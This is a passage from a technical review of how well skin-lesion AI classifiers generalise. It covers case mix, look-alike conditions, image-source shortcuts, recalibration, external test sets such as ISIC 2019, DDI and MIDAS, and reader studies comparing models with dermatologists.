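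Skin infections such as ringworm and shingles were more common at Stanford than in the model's training data, while acne, eczema, psoriasis, moles and contact dermatitis were less common. The researchers drew 500 cases from each group of photographs so that the mix of conditions matched the training data, and scored the unchanged model again. They did the same for the Stanford dermatologists' diagnoses.

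| Top-3 accuracy | Original mix | Mix matched to training data |
|---|---|---|
| Model, clinic photographs | 73.6% | 83.6% |
| Model, patients' photographs | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| Dermatologists, clinic photographs | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Dermatologists, patients' photographs | 87.3% | 88.9% |

The model scored 10 points higher in the matched mix than in the original on clinic photographs and 8 points higher on patients' own, while the dermatologists' results changed by less than two points. On clinic photographs, the model was five points behind the dermatologists in the original mix and six points ahead in the matched one.

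If the matched cases had been easier in general, the dermatologists should have improved too. The model's gain therefore seems to come mainly from familiarity, since the matched set had more of the conditions that were common in its training data. Resemblance still plays a part, because the model missed a case of ringworm only when it ranked at least three other conditions higher, and those presumably looked similar. A model trained on few examples of ringworm has little data for learning what distinguishes it from eczema, so it can confuse the two even if a dermatologist can tell them apart.

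The effect of look-alike conditions is clearer in cases that people also found ambiguous. On clinic photographs, the model was right in 82% of cases when all three panel members agreed, 75% when two agreed and 63% when all three differed. The accuracy of Stanford's dermatologists fell further, from 92% to 75% to 62%. Errors in the reference diagnoses may explain part of both declines, because a diagnosis is more likely to be wrong when the panel disagreed on it.

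The researchers also reversed the experiment. On 1,000 of Google's own test cases, which the model had not trained on, top-3 accuracy was 82.6%. It fell to 78.9% when they resampled those cases to match Stanford's mix. This 3.7-point drop accounts for less than half of the nine-point gap between Google's cases and Stanford's clinic photographs, whereas resampling the Stanford cases had closed the gap completely.

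The two results can both be right if the model handles common conditions equally well in both collections but does worse on Stanford's examples of the less common ones. Resampling Stanford's cases towards the training mix would hide that weakness by giving those conditions less weight. Resampling Google's cases would not reproduce it, because the researchers matched them by 11 broad categories, and the infections within one category could be quite different at Stanford. Chance may also contribute, as the confidence intervals for the resampled Stanford results extend four to six points either side.

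The model often identified the correct diagnosis but ranked it too low. When Rikhye and colleagues let the length of its list vary, with up to seven suggestions for uncertain cases, the list included the correct diagnosis in 84.6% of the clinic cases and 82.5% of the patients' cases. If the model scored a case of ringworm 0.30 for psoriasis, 0.25 for eczema, 0.20 for contact dermatitis and 0.18 for ringworm, the correct diagnosis would rank fourth and the case would count as an error. In a clinic where ringworm is twice as common as in the training data, doubling its score would put it first. The researchers used a more elaborate adjustment called recalibration, which rescales the scores for each broad category without retraining the network.

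They then tried more demanding methods. For all of these, they used a fifth of the Stanford cases to adjust the model and tested it on the rest, 1,340 clinic cases and 400 patients' cases.

| Change to the model | Clinic photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrate the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on the original cases, resampled to Stanford's mix, and recalibrate | 78.1% | 78.4% |
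| Retrain with a random selection of Stanford cases added | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrain with added Stanford cases, mostly of conditions scarce in training | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| The same, and recalibrate | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| Retrain only the final layer on such cases, and recalibrate | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Recalibration is the easiest step and gave about half of the possible improvement on patients' photographs, but only a third on clinic photographs. Rikhye and colleagues say it needs only the expected mix of conditions, but here they fitted it to the 20% of Stanford cases they had set aside, so a clinic with only a list of its usual diagnoses might gain less.

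Retraining only the final layer worked as well as retraining the whole network. The earlier layers turn a photograph into numerical features, and the final layer classifies the condition from those features. The features were evidently good enough to distinguish the unfamiliar conditions, and the model had mainly lacked examples showing which features went with which diagnosis.

Comparing the two ways of adding Stanford cases helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar conditions from that of unfamiliar photographs. A random selection gave the model examples of Stanford's cameras, patients and clinics, yet raised accuracy on clinic photographs by less than two points. Choosing cases mainly from the scarce conditions raised it by 11 points. On patients' photographs, the random selection raised accuracy by seven points and the targeted selection by more than ten.

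Only 334 of the clinic cases and 97 of the patients' cases were growths of any kind, so these figures come mostly from rashes and infections. The size of the gains may not carry over to skin cancer. More training examples might also help less with atypical moles, because even specialists cannot tell some of them from early melanoma without a biopsy.

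## Models tested on image sets from new clinics and with unfamiliar conditions

Resampling the Stanford cases changed the mix of conditions but not the model or the photographs. Most tests on outside images change several things at once. A new clinic has its own cameras and patients, its benign lesions may be harder or easier to classify, and some of its patients have diseases absent from the training images. Scores usually fall in such tests, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much look-alikes contributed. A few studies report enough detail to partly work this out.

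### The 2019 ISIC challenge

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed ISIC's 2019 competition. Teams trained their algorithms on 25,331 dermoscopic images from HAM10000 and BCN20000, covering eight diagnoses. The organisers tested 129 image-only algorithms from 64 teams on 8,238 new images from the same two collections and from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. The test images from Barcelona also included scars, eczema, psoriasis and other conditions absent from the training images. The algorithms were supposed to put these in a ninth class.

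The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the HAM10000 images and 58.8% on the BCN20000 images. A 2026 review, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, describes the 82.0% as the result on a familiar benchmark, but many of the training images also came from Barcelona, the source of BCN20000. The lower accuracy on BCN20000 therefore can't be attributed to a clinic missing from the training data.

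The median results of all the submissions help to separate the causes.

| Test images | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.68 |
| BCN20000, trained diagnoses only | 0.49 |
| BCN20000, including untrained conditions | 0.42 |

If an algorithm never recognises the ninth class but does as well as before on the other eight, its balanced accuracy falls to eight ninths of its earlier value, from 0.49 to about 0.44. That accounts for most of the drop from 0.49 to 0.42.

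The larger fall, from 0.68 to 0.49, occurred with the same eight diagnoses, so conditions missing from the training data can't explain it. A change in the share of each diagnosis can't explain it either, because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on those shares. The remaining possible explanations are harder examples within each diagnosis, poorer images, and differences between the sources in how doctors took the photographs or established the diagnoses. The best algorithm's results were similar. If its 58.8% covers all nine classes, it averaged about 66% on the eight it had trained on, 16 points below its HAM10000 result.

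Results for individual diagnoses narrow the possibilities. The table shows the average share of images that the top 25 algorithms classified correctly in BCN20000 and in three of the sources of the HAM10000 test images.

| True diagnosis | Barcelona | Queensland | Vienna, recent images | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 70% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 81% | 87% | 89% | 84% |
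| Mole | 74% | 73% | 88% | 92% |
| Benign keratosis | 42% | 75% | 78% | 80% |

The algorithms recognised melanoma about as often in Barcelona as elsewhere, but they recognised far fewer of the benign keratoses. They misclassified 27% of Barcelona's keratoses as cancer, compared with 8–17% in the other three sources. Harder keratoses would explain this pattern better than blurred or badly lit images, which would probably have made melanomas harder to recognise too. One would also expect harder keratoses at a hospital that receives difficult cases from its region.

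The share of cancers in the training images could also explain these results. About half of Barcelona's training images show cancers, a much higher share than in HAM10000. An algorithm that recognized Barcelona's images might have classified ambiguous ones as cancer more often. That would have produced more false alarms on keratoses and kept melanoma detection high, even if the keratoses were no harder to classify. The competition's results therefore don't separate the effect of look-alikes from that of other differences between the sources.

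Comparing the same algorithms' results on lesions with the same diagnosis comes closer to isolating the effect of lesion difficulty. The algorithms recognised 83% of pigmented moles but only 35% of unpigmented ones, and they mistook 24% of the unpigmented moles for basal cell carcinoma. They recognised 82% of moles without a crust and 35% of those with one. They also recognised 84% of moles on the trunk but only 34% of those on the head and neck, where sun damage can change a mole's appearance. The images may still differ in other ways. For example, the crusted moles could have come mostly from one hospital.

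### Conditions absent from the training images

The top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of the images of harmless conditions absent from their training data as malignant (32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma). By comparison, they classified about 12% of moles and 22% of benign keratoses as malignant. If doctors had acted on these classifications, nearly half of the patients with the unfamiliar conditions might have had a biopsy.

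The algorithms labelled 44% of scars and 36% of inflammatory lesions as basal cell carcinoma, which Combalia and colleagues attribute to the pink colour all three share. For normal variations in skin colour, such as dark patches, the algorithms' most common answer was melanoma, at 31%. The lack of training examples of these conditions and their resemblance to cancers in the training data both contributed to the false alarms, but the test cannot measure the two effects separately.

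A typical classifier also divides a total score of 1 among the diagnoses it was trained on, so it has to score a scar as one or more of them even if none is correct. To address this, some teams treated an evenly spread score as a sign of doubt. The best-performing team collected its own images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, and trained a model to recognise them as outside the trained diagnoses. Its algorithm still identified only 1.6% of the untrained conditions. The scoring may have discouraged teams from using the ninth class, which was for these conditions, because it counted for only one ninth of the total and assigning images to it freely could lose points on the other eight.

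Eighteen dermatologists experienced in dermoscopy also gave 2,460 ratings on 1,269 of the test images, in batches of 30 designed to include five images of conditions absent from the training data. They chose from the same nine classes and did not know how common each class was.

| Share classified correctly | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained conditions | 26% | 6% | 1% |
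| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |

The dermatologists averaged 15.7 correct answers out of 30, and the best algorithm averaged 19.0. They clearly did better than the top algorithms only on conditions that the algorithms had not been trained on. Even then, the dermatologists recognised only about a quarter of the images, although these conditions included scars and eczema, which dermatologists know well. Many of the images must have been hard to interpret without the patient's history, and some probably looked like skin cancer.

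More recently, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar diseases from that of skin tone. They trained a network on HAM10000 and the 2019 competition images, then fitted a simple classifier to the numerical features it produced, without training the network further. Balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the familiar diagnoses. It was 0.21 on SCIN, a set of photographs of mostly non-cancerous conditions, where the task was to sort images into seven broad categories such as inflammatory and infectious. Guessing would have given 0.14.

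Scores fell less for networks with broader training. DermLIP, trained on many kinds of skin disease, fell from 0.52 to 0.36. DINOv3, trained on everyday photographs with no specialist training on skin, fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

Kunwor and colleagues tested whether the cancer network merely lacked the right labels. For each image, they found the ten others with the most similar features and counted how many had the same label. The share with the same label exceeded chance by 42 percentage points on familiar images but by only 6 on SCIN, so the network barely grouped images of the same unfamiliar disease together. By contrast, retraining the final layer was enough for the Google model that Rikhye and colleagues tested. Its features still worked for the rarer conditions, possibly because it had trained on hundreds of conditions.

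In a separate test on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, the gap between skin-tone groups was 0.10–0.18, with no consistent direction. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. But the cancer network was trained on dermoscopic images, and SCIN contains ordinary photographs, so the fall to 0.21 is partly due to the different kind of image. Each skin-tone group also had only 55–77 test images. The SCIN task was to sort diseases into categories, so the results don't show how many harmless conditions the network would have classified as cancer.

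### Learning the image source

Some of the 2019 test images came from MoleMax, the camera system used in Vienna's follow-up programme. The top 25 algorithms correctly classified 99.0% of the moles in these images but misclassified every melanoma as a mole.

Nearly every MoleMax image in the training data shows a mole, so an algorithm could score almost perfectly on these images just by recognising the system's lighting, colour or framing. Combalia and colleagues think the contrast between sources probably reflects their different mixes of moles and melanomas.

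The 0% result for melanomas is weaker evidence than it appears, because the group probably contained very few of them. Melanomas are rare in the MoleMax training images. These were also lesions that dermatologists had been content to monitor, so they may have looked like moles to anyone. To test whether the camera was responsible, researchers could photograph the same melanomas and moles with MoleMax and with another system. If an algorithm's answers changed with the camera, it had learned to recognize the image source.

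Developers at Stanford found a similar shortcut. Justin Ko, a dermatologist there, said in Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer diagnosis from science fiction to reality* that their algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if a ruler was visible. In their images, doctors had placed rulers beside cancers more often than beside other lesions.

Shortcuts and a shortage of look-alikes can both inflate a score, but detecting them requires different tests. Adding difficult moles to a test set wouldn't expose the MoleMax shortcut if the new images came from the same camera, because the algorithm would classify those moles as benign too. An algorithm that isn't influenced by the camera can still misclassify irritated keratoses.

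### Biopsied lesions from other hospitals

Accuracy doesn't always drop much when a model is tested on images from a new hospital. Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms*, tested an algorithm called ModelDerm on photographs of 10,426 biopsied cases, 1,222 of them malignant, from Severance Hospital in Seoul. None of the training images taken from hospital archives came from Severance. ModelDerm's AUC was 0.863, compared with 0.896 in an earlier test on 386 cases from its developers' own source.

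The new test was much broader, with 34 kinds of benign growth instead of a few. They included 2,370 seborrhoeic keratoses, 1,501 cysts and 1,441 moles. Conditions the model hadn't been trained on had little effect on the results because they made up so few cases. Removing them, along with conditions that had fewer than ten cases, took out 111 cases and raised the AUC only to 0.870.

Look-alikes were probably scarce as well, even though every lesion had been biopsied. The examining doctors recorded up to three possible diagnoses before each biopsy. Their first diagnosis was benign for 95.6% of the benign lesions, and for 83.8% they listed no cancer. Most of these lesions must have been removed for reasons other than a strong suspicion of cancer. The set also contained no scars or inflammatory diseases. It is therefore good evidence that ModelDerm could work at another Korean hospital and on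 many kinds of growth, but it provides little evidence about the model's accuracy on difficult benign lesions.

An earlier network from the same group did worse. Its developers had reported an AUC of 0.91, but when another team tested it on 100 lesions from the ISIC archive, it correctly diagnosed only 29, according to Du‐Harpur and colleagues. Critics published a letter titled "Automated Dermatological Diagnosis: Hype or Reality?", and the developers published one on how to read the network's scores, *Interpretation of the Outputs of a Deep Learning Model* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2018). In a commentary on both letters, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a Stanford group wrote that the clinical value of such tools depends on whether they stay accurate across many diagnostic situations.

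Naming the exact disease is much harder than ranking cancers above benign lesions, which is what the AUC measures here. In Seoul, ModelDerm's first diagnosis was right in 49% of cases, while its AUC on the same cases was 0.88. The 29 correct answers in the outside test of the older network therefore don't support Du-Harpur and colleagues' inference that its AUC must have been far below 0.91. The test shows that the network often named the wrong disease, but not how often it mistook a benign lesion for cancer, so it can't show the effect of look-alikes.

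#### Diverse Dermatology Images

ModelDerm did much worse on a set of American photographs called Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues introduced the set in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). It contains 656 images of lesions biopsied at Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020, 171 malignant and 485 benign, from patients with a wide range of skin tones. The researchers also tested DeepDerm, which they had built to resemble the 2017 network by Esteva and colleagues, and a network trained on HAM10000.

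| AUC | Earlier tests | DDI, all 656 images | DDI, 564 images of common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Leaving out uncommon conditions recovered between a sixth and a third of the performance each model had lost. The improvement seems to have come from removing uncommon cancers, since ModelDerm's sensitivity rose from 36% to 47% while its specificity stayed at 83%. DeepDerm showed the same pattern. The excluded images showed 48 uncommon cancers, such as Kaposi sarcoma and lymphomas of the skin, and ModelDerm had flagged only about four of them. At the thresholds used, uncommon benign conditions were no more likely to cause false alarms than common ones.

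Most of the loss remained, and the study does not isolate a single cause. All the benign lesions had been biopsied, and Daneshjou and colleagues say that the set contains a disproportionate number of ambiguous lesions. But the HAM10000 network had also trained only on dermoscopic images and was tested here on ordinary photographs. An earlier analysis, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), notes that some of DeepDerm's training images came from the same sites as DDI. An unfamiliar clinic is therefore a less likely explanation for DeepDerm's poor result.

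All three models also had a lower AUC on the darkest skin than on the lightest, with gaps of 0.09 to 0.15. These gaps overstate the effect of skin tone because 32 of the 48 cancers in the darkest group were uncommon types, compared with 7 of 49 in the lightest, even though the researchers had matched the two groups closely. Among common conditions, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, but gaps of 0.09 for DeepDerm and 0.13 for the HAM10000 network remained. This second comparison included only 16 cancers from the darkest group.

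The researchers then trained DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network further on 60% of the DDI images and tested them on a held-out 20%. The networks' AUCs rose to 0.72–0.77, and they performed no worse on dark skin than on light skin. Although the new training images covered the same clinics, cameras, skin tones and diseases as the test images, the AUCs remained well below the earlier 0.88 and 0.92. Two plausible reasons for the remaining gap are difficult benign lesions and the small number of new training images, about 390.

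The HAM10000 network also shows that high specificity alone can make a model seem better at handling look-alikes than it is. It correctly classified 99% of the benign lesions in DDI, all of which had been biopsied, but flagged only 6% of the cancers. Its threshold, chosen on the original test images, was far too high for the new ones.

#### MIDAS

The DDI researchers chose images from old records. *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, by Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, instead draws on 796 people with 1,290 lesions, who were enrolled at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic before their diagnoses were known. Most of the photographs were taken by dermoscopy or from 15 cm or 30 cm away. The main analysis tested four published models on the 1,046 lesions that were biopsied.

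| Model | Earlier result | MIDAS result |
|---|---|---|
| ADAE (melanoma only) | AUC 0.857, sensitivity 97%, specificity 37% | AUC 0.82, sensitivity 97%, specificity 13% |
| HCI (any malignancy) | Sensitivity 59%, specificity 93% | Sensitivity 58%, specificity 78% |
| ModelDerm (any malignancy) | AUC 0.86, sensitivity 63%, specificity 90% | AUC 0.68, sensitivity 47%, specificity 79% |
| DeepDerm (three-way classification) | Accuracy 72% | Accuracy 43% |

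ADAE and HCI had lower specificity but almost unchanged sensitivity, as expected when benign lesions are harder to classify and the threshold stays fixed. ADAE's earlier specificity of 37% comes from the PROVE-AI study, which also used biopsied lesions.

ADAE's specificity of 13% is low partly because of how the researchers counted other cancers. Its overall accuracy of 21% is possible only if they counted every lesion other than melanoma as a negative, including basal cell carcinomas, which made up a fifth of the set. Many of its false alarms were therefore on other cancers that needed treatment. But specificity rose only to 17% when the researchers restricted the test to moles, melanomas and related growths, so the other cancers explain only a small part of the low specificity.

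ModelDerm is a useful comparison because the earlier figures in the table are its results from Seoul. The doctors' diagnoses indicate how hard each set was. Before the biopsy, doctors in Seoul put a benign diagnosis first for 95.6% of the benign lesions, while Stanford dermatologists did so for 80.0%. The benign lesions in MIDAS evidently looked more like cancer to the doctors, and ModelDerm's specificity fell by 11 points. Stanford's dermatologists may also have been quicker to suspect cancer, since their sensitivity was higher (78%, compared with 70% in Seoul). Look-alikes cannot account for the 16-point fall in ModelDerm's sensitivity, so different cameras, patients or cancers must have played a part.

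MIDAS has several photographs of each lesion, so researchers can use it to isolate the effect of photography. DeepDerm detected 30% of malignant lesions in photographs taken from 15 cm and only 17% in photographs taken from 30 cm. Case mix can't explain the difference, because the lesions were the same.

The image set includes 244 control lesions that were not biopsied. They came from the same clinics and were photographed in the same way, but Chiou and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. Comparing each model's specificity on these controls with its specificity on the biopsied benign lesions would directly measure how much look-alikes affect specificity.

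### General-purpose models and newer classifiers

The models in DDI and MIDAS were built to classify skin conditions, but many people now show photographs to general-purpose AI models instead. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested two of the most capable general-purpose models available in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Lynch, a dermatologist, drew 200 biopsy-confirmed lesions from MILK10k, half of which were moles or seborrhoeic keratoses. Each model received a close-up and a dermoscopic image, with no medical history, and had to name the most likely of six diagnoses or respond that it was unsure.

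For comparison, Lynch further trained Inception v3, a network design from 2015, on 68,011 images from the ISIC archive. Lynch removed the test lesions and all other photographs of the same patients from the training data.

| Correct first diagnosis | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | 16 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Seborrhoeic keratoses | 13 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
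| Melanomas | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Basal cell carcinomas | 25 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Squamous cell carcinomas | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Actinic keratoses | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| All lesions | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but it also gave that diagnosis to 50 other lesions, 14 of which were melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 similarly diagnosed actinic keratosis 53 times when there were only 20 cases. Inception v3 made a more dangerous kind of error on melanoma. It misdiagnosed 17 melanomas, calling eight of them moles and six seborrhoeic keratoses.

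The 20-point gap between Inception v3 and the other two models is too large to be chance, even with 200 lesions. Results for single diagnoses are much less certain. Claude Fable 5.1 correctly identified 6 of 50 seborrhoeic keratoses, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 24%. It correctly identified 33 moles and Inception v3 identified 37, a difference that could easily be chance.

Lynch used one prompt and each model's default settings. A different prompt, a description of the patient or a few labelled examples might change the results, so the test doesn't establish the best these models can do. Inception v3 also had an advantage, because its training images came from the archive that hosts MILK10k. Only exact diagnoses count as correct, so calling a mole a seborrhoeic keratosis is an error even though both are benign.

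Every benign lesion in the test had been biopsied, so the results cannot show how much better the models would do on ordinary ones.

The separate counts show how much the mix of benign lesions affects comparisons between models. In Lynch's test, which had equal numbers of moles and keratoses, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised 39% of the benign lesions and GPT-6 Astra 29%. If nine in ten had been moles, the same success rates on each type of lesion would have given 61% and 31%. With nine in ten keratoses, GPT-6 Astra would have scored higher, at 27% to Claude Fable 5.1's 17%.

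Specialised classifiers have also improved. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports a test in which PanDerm, a network pretrained on a broad range of skin images, correctly diagnosed 72.2% of cases. An older convolutional network correctly diagnosed 56.7% of the same cases, so the difference must come from the software and its training.

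When the AI models only had to separate malignant from benign lesions, they correctly classified 94–97% of the benign lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Together, these figures imply a sensitivity of only about 67–70%. Part of the high specificity may therefore reflect a tendency to label lesions benign rather than an ability to recognise look-alikes.

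## Comparisons of AI with dermatologists on the same cases

A reader study tests a group of doctors, called readers, and an AI model on the same cases, then scores both against the same diagnoses. A model's specificity of 94% is easier to judge if one knows how many of the same lesions a dermatologist would have judged benign. An easy test set raises both scores, but it can still favour either the doctors or the model, because they make mistakes on different lesions.

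Suppose a model correctly identifies 95% of moles as benign but only 60% of seborrhoeic keratoses, while dermatologists correctly identify 75% of the moles and 90% of the keratoses. If all the benign lesions in the test set are moles, the model's accuracy on them is 20 percentage points higher than the dermatologists'. If half are moles and half are keratoses, the dermatologists are more accurate, at 82.5% compared with 77.5% for the model.

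The result also depends on how much the doctors know about the patient. In a clinic, a dermatologist can ask how long a lesion has been there, feel it and compare it with the patient's other moles. Many reader studies give the doctors only a single image. In the Seoul study by Han and colleagues, *Assessment of deep neural networks*, ModelDerm was about as good as 44 dermatologists at judging from photographs whether lesions were malignant. But the doctors who had examined the patients named the exact disease more often than ModelDerm (65% compared with 43%, averaged over the diagnoses).

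Averaging many dermatologists' results can make them look worse than they are. Suppose one dermatologist has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and a less cautious colleague has 65% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Their averages are 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. A model that could match either doctor by changing its threshold would normally beat those averages at a threshold in between, perhaps with 78% specificity at 80% sensitivity. Its specificity would then seem eight points better than the doctors', even though the model can only match each of them at their own thresholds.

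### The studies behind the claim that AI beats dermatologists

After Esteva and colleagues published their results in 2017, several larger reader studies reported that networks outperformed dermatologists. *Man against machine* (Haenssle and colleagues, 2018) tested a network against 58 dermatologists from 17 countries. A German group published *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists* (2019) and a larger comparison, *Deep neural networks are superior to dermatologists in melanoma image classification* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019). *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019) compared 139 algorithms from ISIC's 2018 competition with 511 dermatologists, trainees and general practitioners.

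| Study | Dermoscopic images | Benign lesions | AI's margin over the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Man against machine* | 100 | Moles | Specificity 82.5% v 71.3%, at 86.6% sensitivity |
| *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists* | 100 | 80 moles | Specificity 86.5% v 60%, at 74.1% sensitivity |
| Brinker and colleagues | 804 | 402 biopsied moles | Sensitivity 82.3% v 67.2%; specificity 77.9% v 62.2% |
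| Tschandl and colleagues | 1,511, in batches of 30 | Moles, benign keratoses, blood-vessel lesions, dermatofibromas | About two more correct diagnoses per 30 |

Only the 2018 study set out to use difficult lesions. According to Medical Xpress' *Man against machine* (2018), a news release about the study, the researchers selected 100 of the most difficult lesions from a set of 300, so a shortage of hard examples can't explain the network's lead. But the range of diagnoses was narrow. The dermatologists had to choose between melanoma and a benign mole, and the set lacked some types of lesion, such as pigmented basal cell carcinoma, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neural network bests dermatologists in lesion classification test*. If the researchers judged difficulty by eye, the selection may also have been harder for doctors than for the network.

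Four weeks later, the same dermatologists judged the lesions again with a close-up photograph and the patient's age, sex and lesion site. Their sensitivity rose to 88.9% and their specificity to 75.7%. At that sensitivity, the network, still using only the dermoscopic image, had a specificity of 82.5%, so its lead in specificity shrank from 11 percentage points to seven. The true lead was probably even smaller, because the researchers compared the network with the doctors' average sensitivity and specificity.

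The test with 157 dermatologists had a wider margin but included only 20 melanomas. Brinker and colleagues later called that set too small to demonstrate a systematic advantage, and built the 804-image set to replace it. These are apparently the images that Hekler and colleagues relabelled in their study of training labels.

In the larger test, the researchers compared the majority vote of about 21 dermatologists on each image with the average of the network's repeated runs. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single doctor, so this comparison is unlikely to have exaggerated the network's lead.

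But the question may have put the dermatologists at a disadvantage. They had to choose between biopsying or treating each lesion and reassuring the patient. Choosing to biopsy an atypical mole counted as an error, even though the doctor who saw the patient had made the same choice. The original doctors had a specificity of zero on these moles, because only moles that somebody had removed could enter the set. The comparison shows that the network could separate melanomas from moles better than dermatologists who saw only an image, but not that those dermatologists should have left the moles alone.

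The network also trained on images from the ISIC archive, which supplied the test images. In a preliminary experiment mentioned by Brinker and colleagues, a network trained on ISIC images did worse on PH2, but further training on 100 PH2 images fully restored its performance. Look-alikes are an unlikely cause of the drop, since PH2 contains almost no biopsied moles. Differences in cameras or lighting are more plausible.

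Fryman (2019), in *Physicians Versus Machine-Learning Algorithms in Classifying Pigmented Skin Lesions*, points out that earlier studies had tested only the distinction between melanomas and moles, whereas Tschandl and colleagues covered seven disease categories and many benign lesions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Machine learning outperforms human dermatologists in diagnosing pigmented skin lesions* gives the algorithms' average lead over human readers as about two correct diagnoses in a batch of 30, or seven percentage points. That average includes both weak and strong algorithms, and both general practitioners and specialists. It also counts exact diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether the algorithms or the human readers raised more false alarms on benign lesions. LISAvienna, a life-science organisation in Vienna, adds that the readers were not told the patients' ages and that the algorithms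 were significantly less accurate on lesions from centres that had supplied no training images.

### A broader set and better-informed doctors

Haenssle, Fink and colleagues then changed both the lesions and the information provided. Their *Man against machine reloaded* (2020) compared Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial successor to the 2018 network, with 96 dermatologists. The 100 cases included several types of skin cancer and a wide range of benign lesions, three quarters of which had been biopsied. The reported percentages imply that 40 lesions were malignant or premalignant and 60 were benign.

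The network's sensitivity was 95.0% and its specificity 76.7%. It correctly classified as benign 90% of moles, 80% of benign blood-vessel growths, 70% of seborrhoeic keratoses, 60% of dermatofibromas and 50% of flat sun spots. These groups were small, so the exact order could be due to chance. But a test with only the moles would have given a specificity of 90%, 13 points higher than on the full set.

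| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Moleanalyzer-Pro | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Dermatologists, dermoscopic image only | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| Dermatologists, with close-up and case details | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Experts, with close-up and case details | 94.8% | 84.4% |

With the additional information, the dermatologists did about as well as the network, and those with more than five years' experience did slightly better. The figures in the table describe what the dermatologists would do about each lesion. The researchers counted a follow-up visit as a correct decision for a benign lesion, so doctors could be cautious without lowering their specificity.

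The researchers also asked the dermatologists whether each lesion was benign or malignant. With full information, the dermatologists had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 82.4%. According to the paper's abstract, the network outperformed them on this question. It did have higher sensitivity, but the dermatologists had higher overall accuracy (85.7% compared with 84.0%), a statistically significant difference.

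The prospective studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed also found little overall difference between AI and dermatologists. Dermatologists' pooled sensitivity was 78.6%, about two percentage points below AI's, and specificity was almost equal.

### A test with rare and atypical lesions

The most detailed recent comparison is *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,117 cases from a dermoscopy testing platform. The set deliberately included rare and atypical lesions, and its images varied in quality as they do in routine practice. Each case had a photograph, a dermoscopic image, the patient's details and the history of the lesion. PanDerm correctly diagnosed 72.2% of the cases.

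In all, 652 physicians, with a median age of 33, completed 1,092 tests. Each test had 100 cases drawn at random from the set and balanced by case type. The main measure was the share of cases assigned to the correct one of nine diagnostic categories.

| Reader or model | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
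| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |

The older network did worse than every group of physicians, including beginners. This result differs sharply from those of 2018 and 2019, and the difficult lesions may be part of the reason. But Anriot and colleagues didn't report the same models' results on an easier set, so the size of that effect is unknown. Another possible reason is that choosing among nine categories is harder than separating melanomas from moles.

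PanDerm did much better on the same cases, though the most experienced physicians still scored two points higher. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) had reported that PanDerm outperformed clinicians at detecting early melanoma.

PanDerm did better than the physicians, however, when the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians, and its specificity was 94%, compared with 65%. Its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' combined verdicts. The physicians' low specificity suggests that many of the benign lesions looked suspicious, although doctors may also be more cautious in a test. PanDerm correctly classified 94% of the benign lesions, which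 is good evidence that current software can tell look-alikes from cancer.

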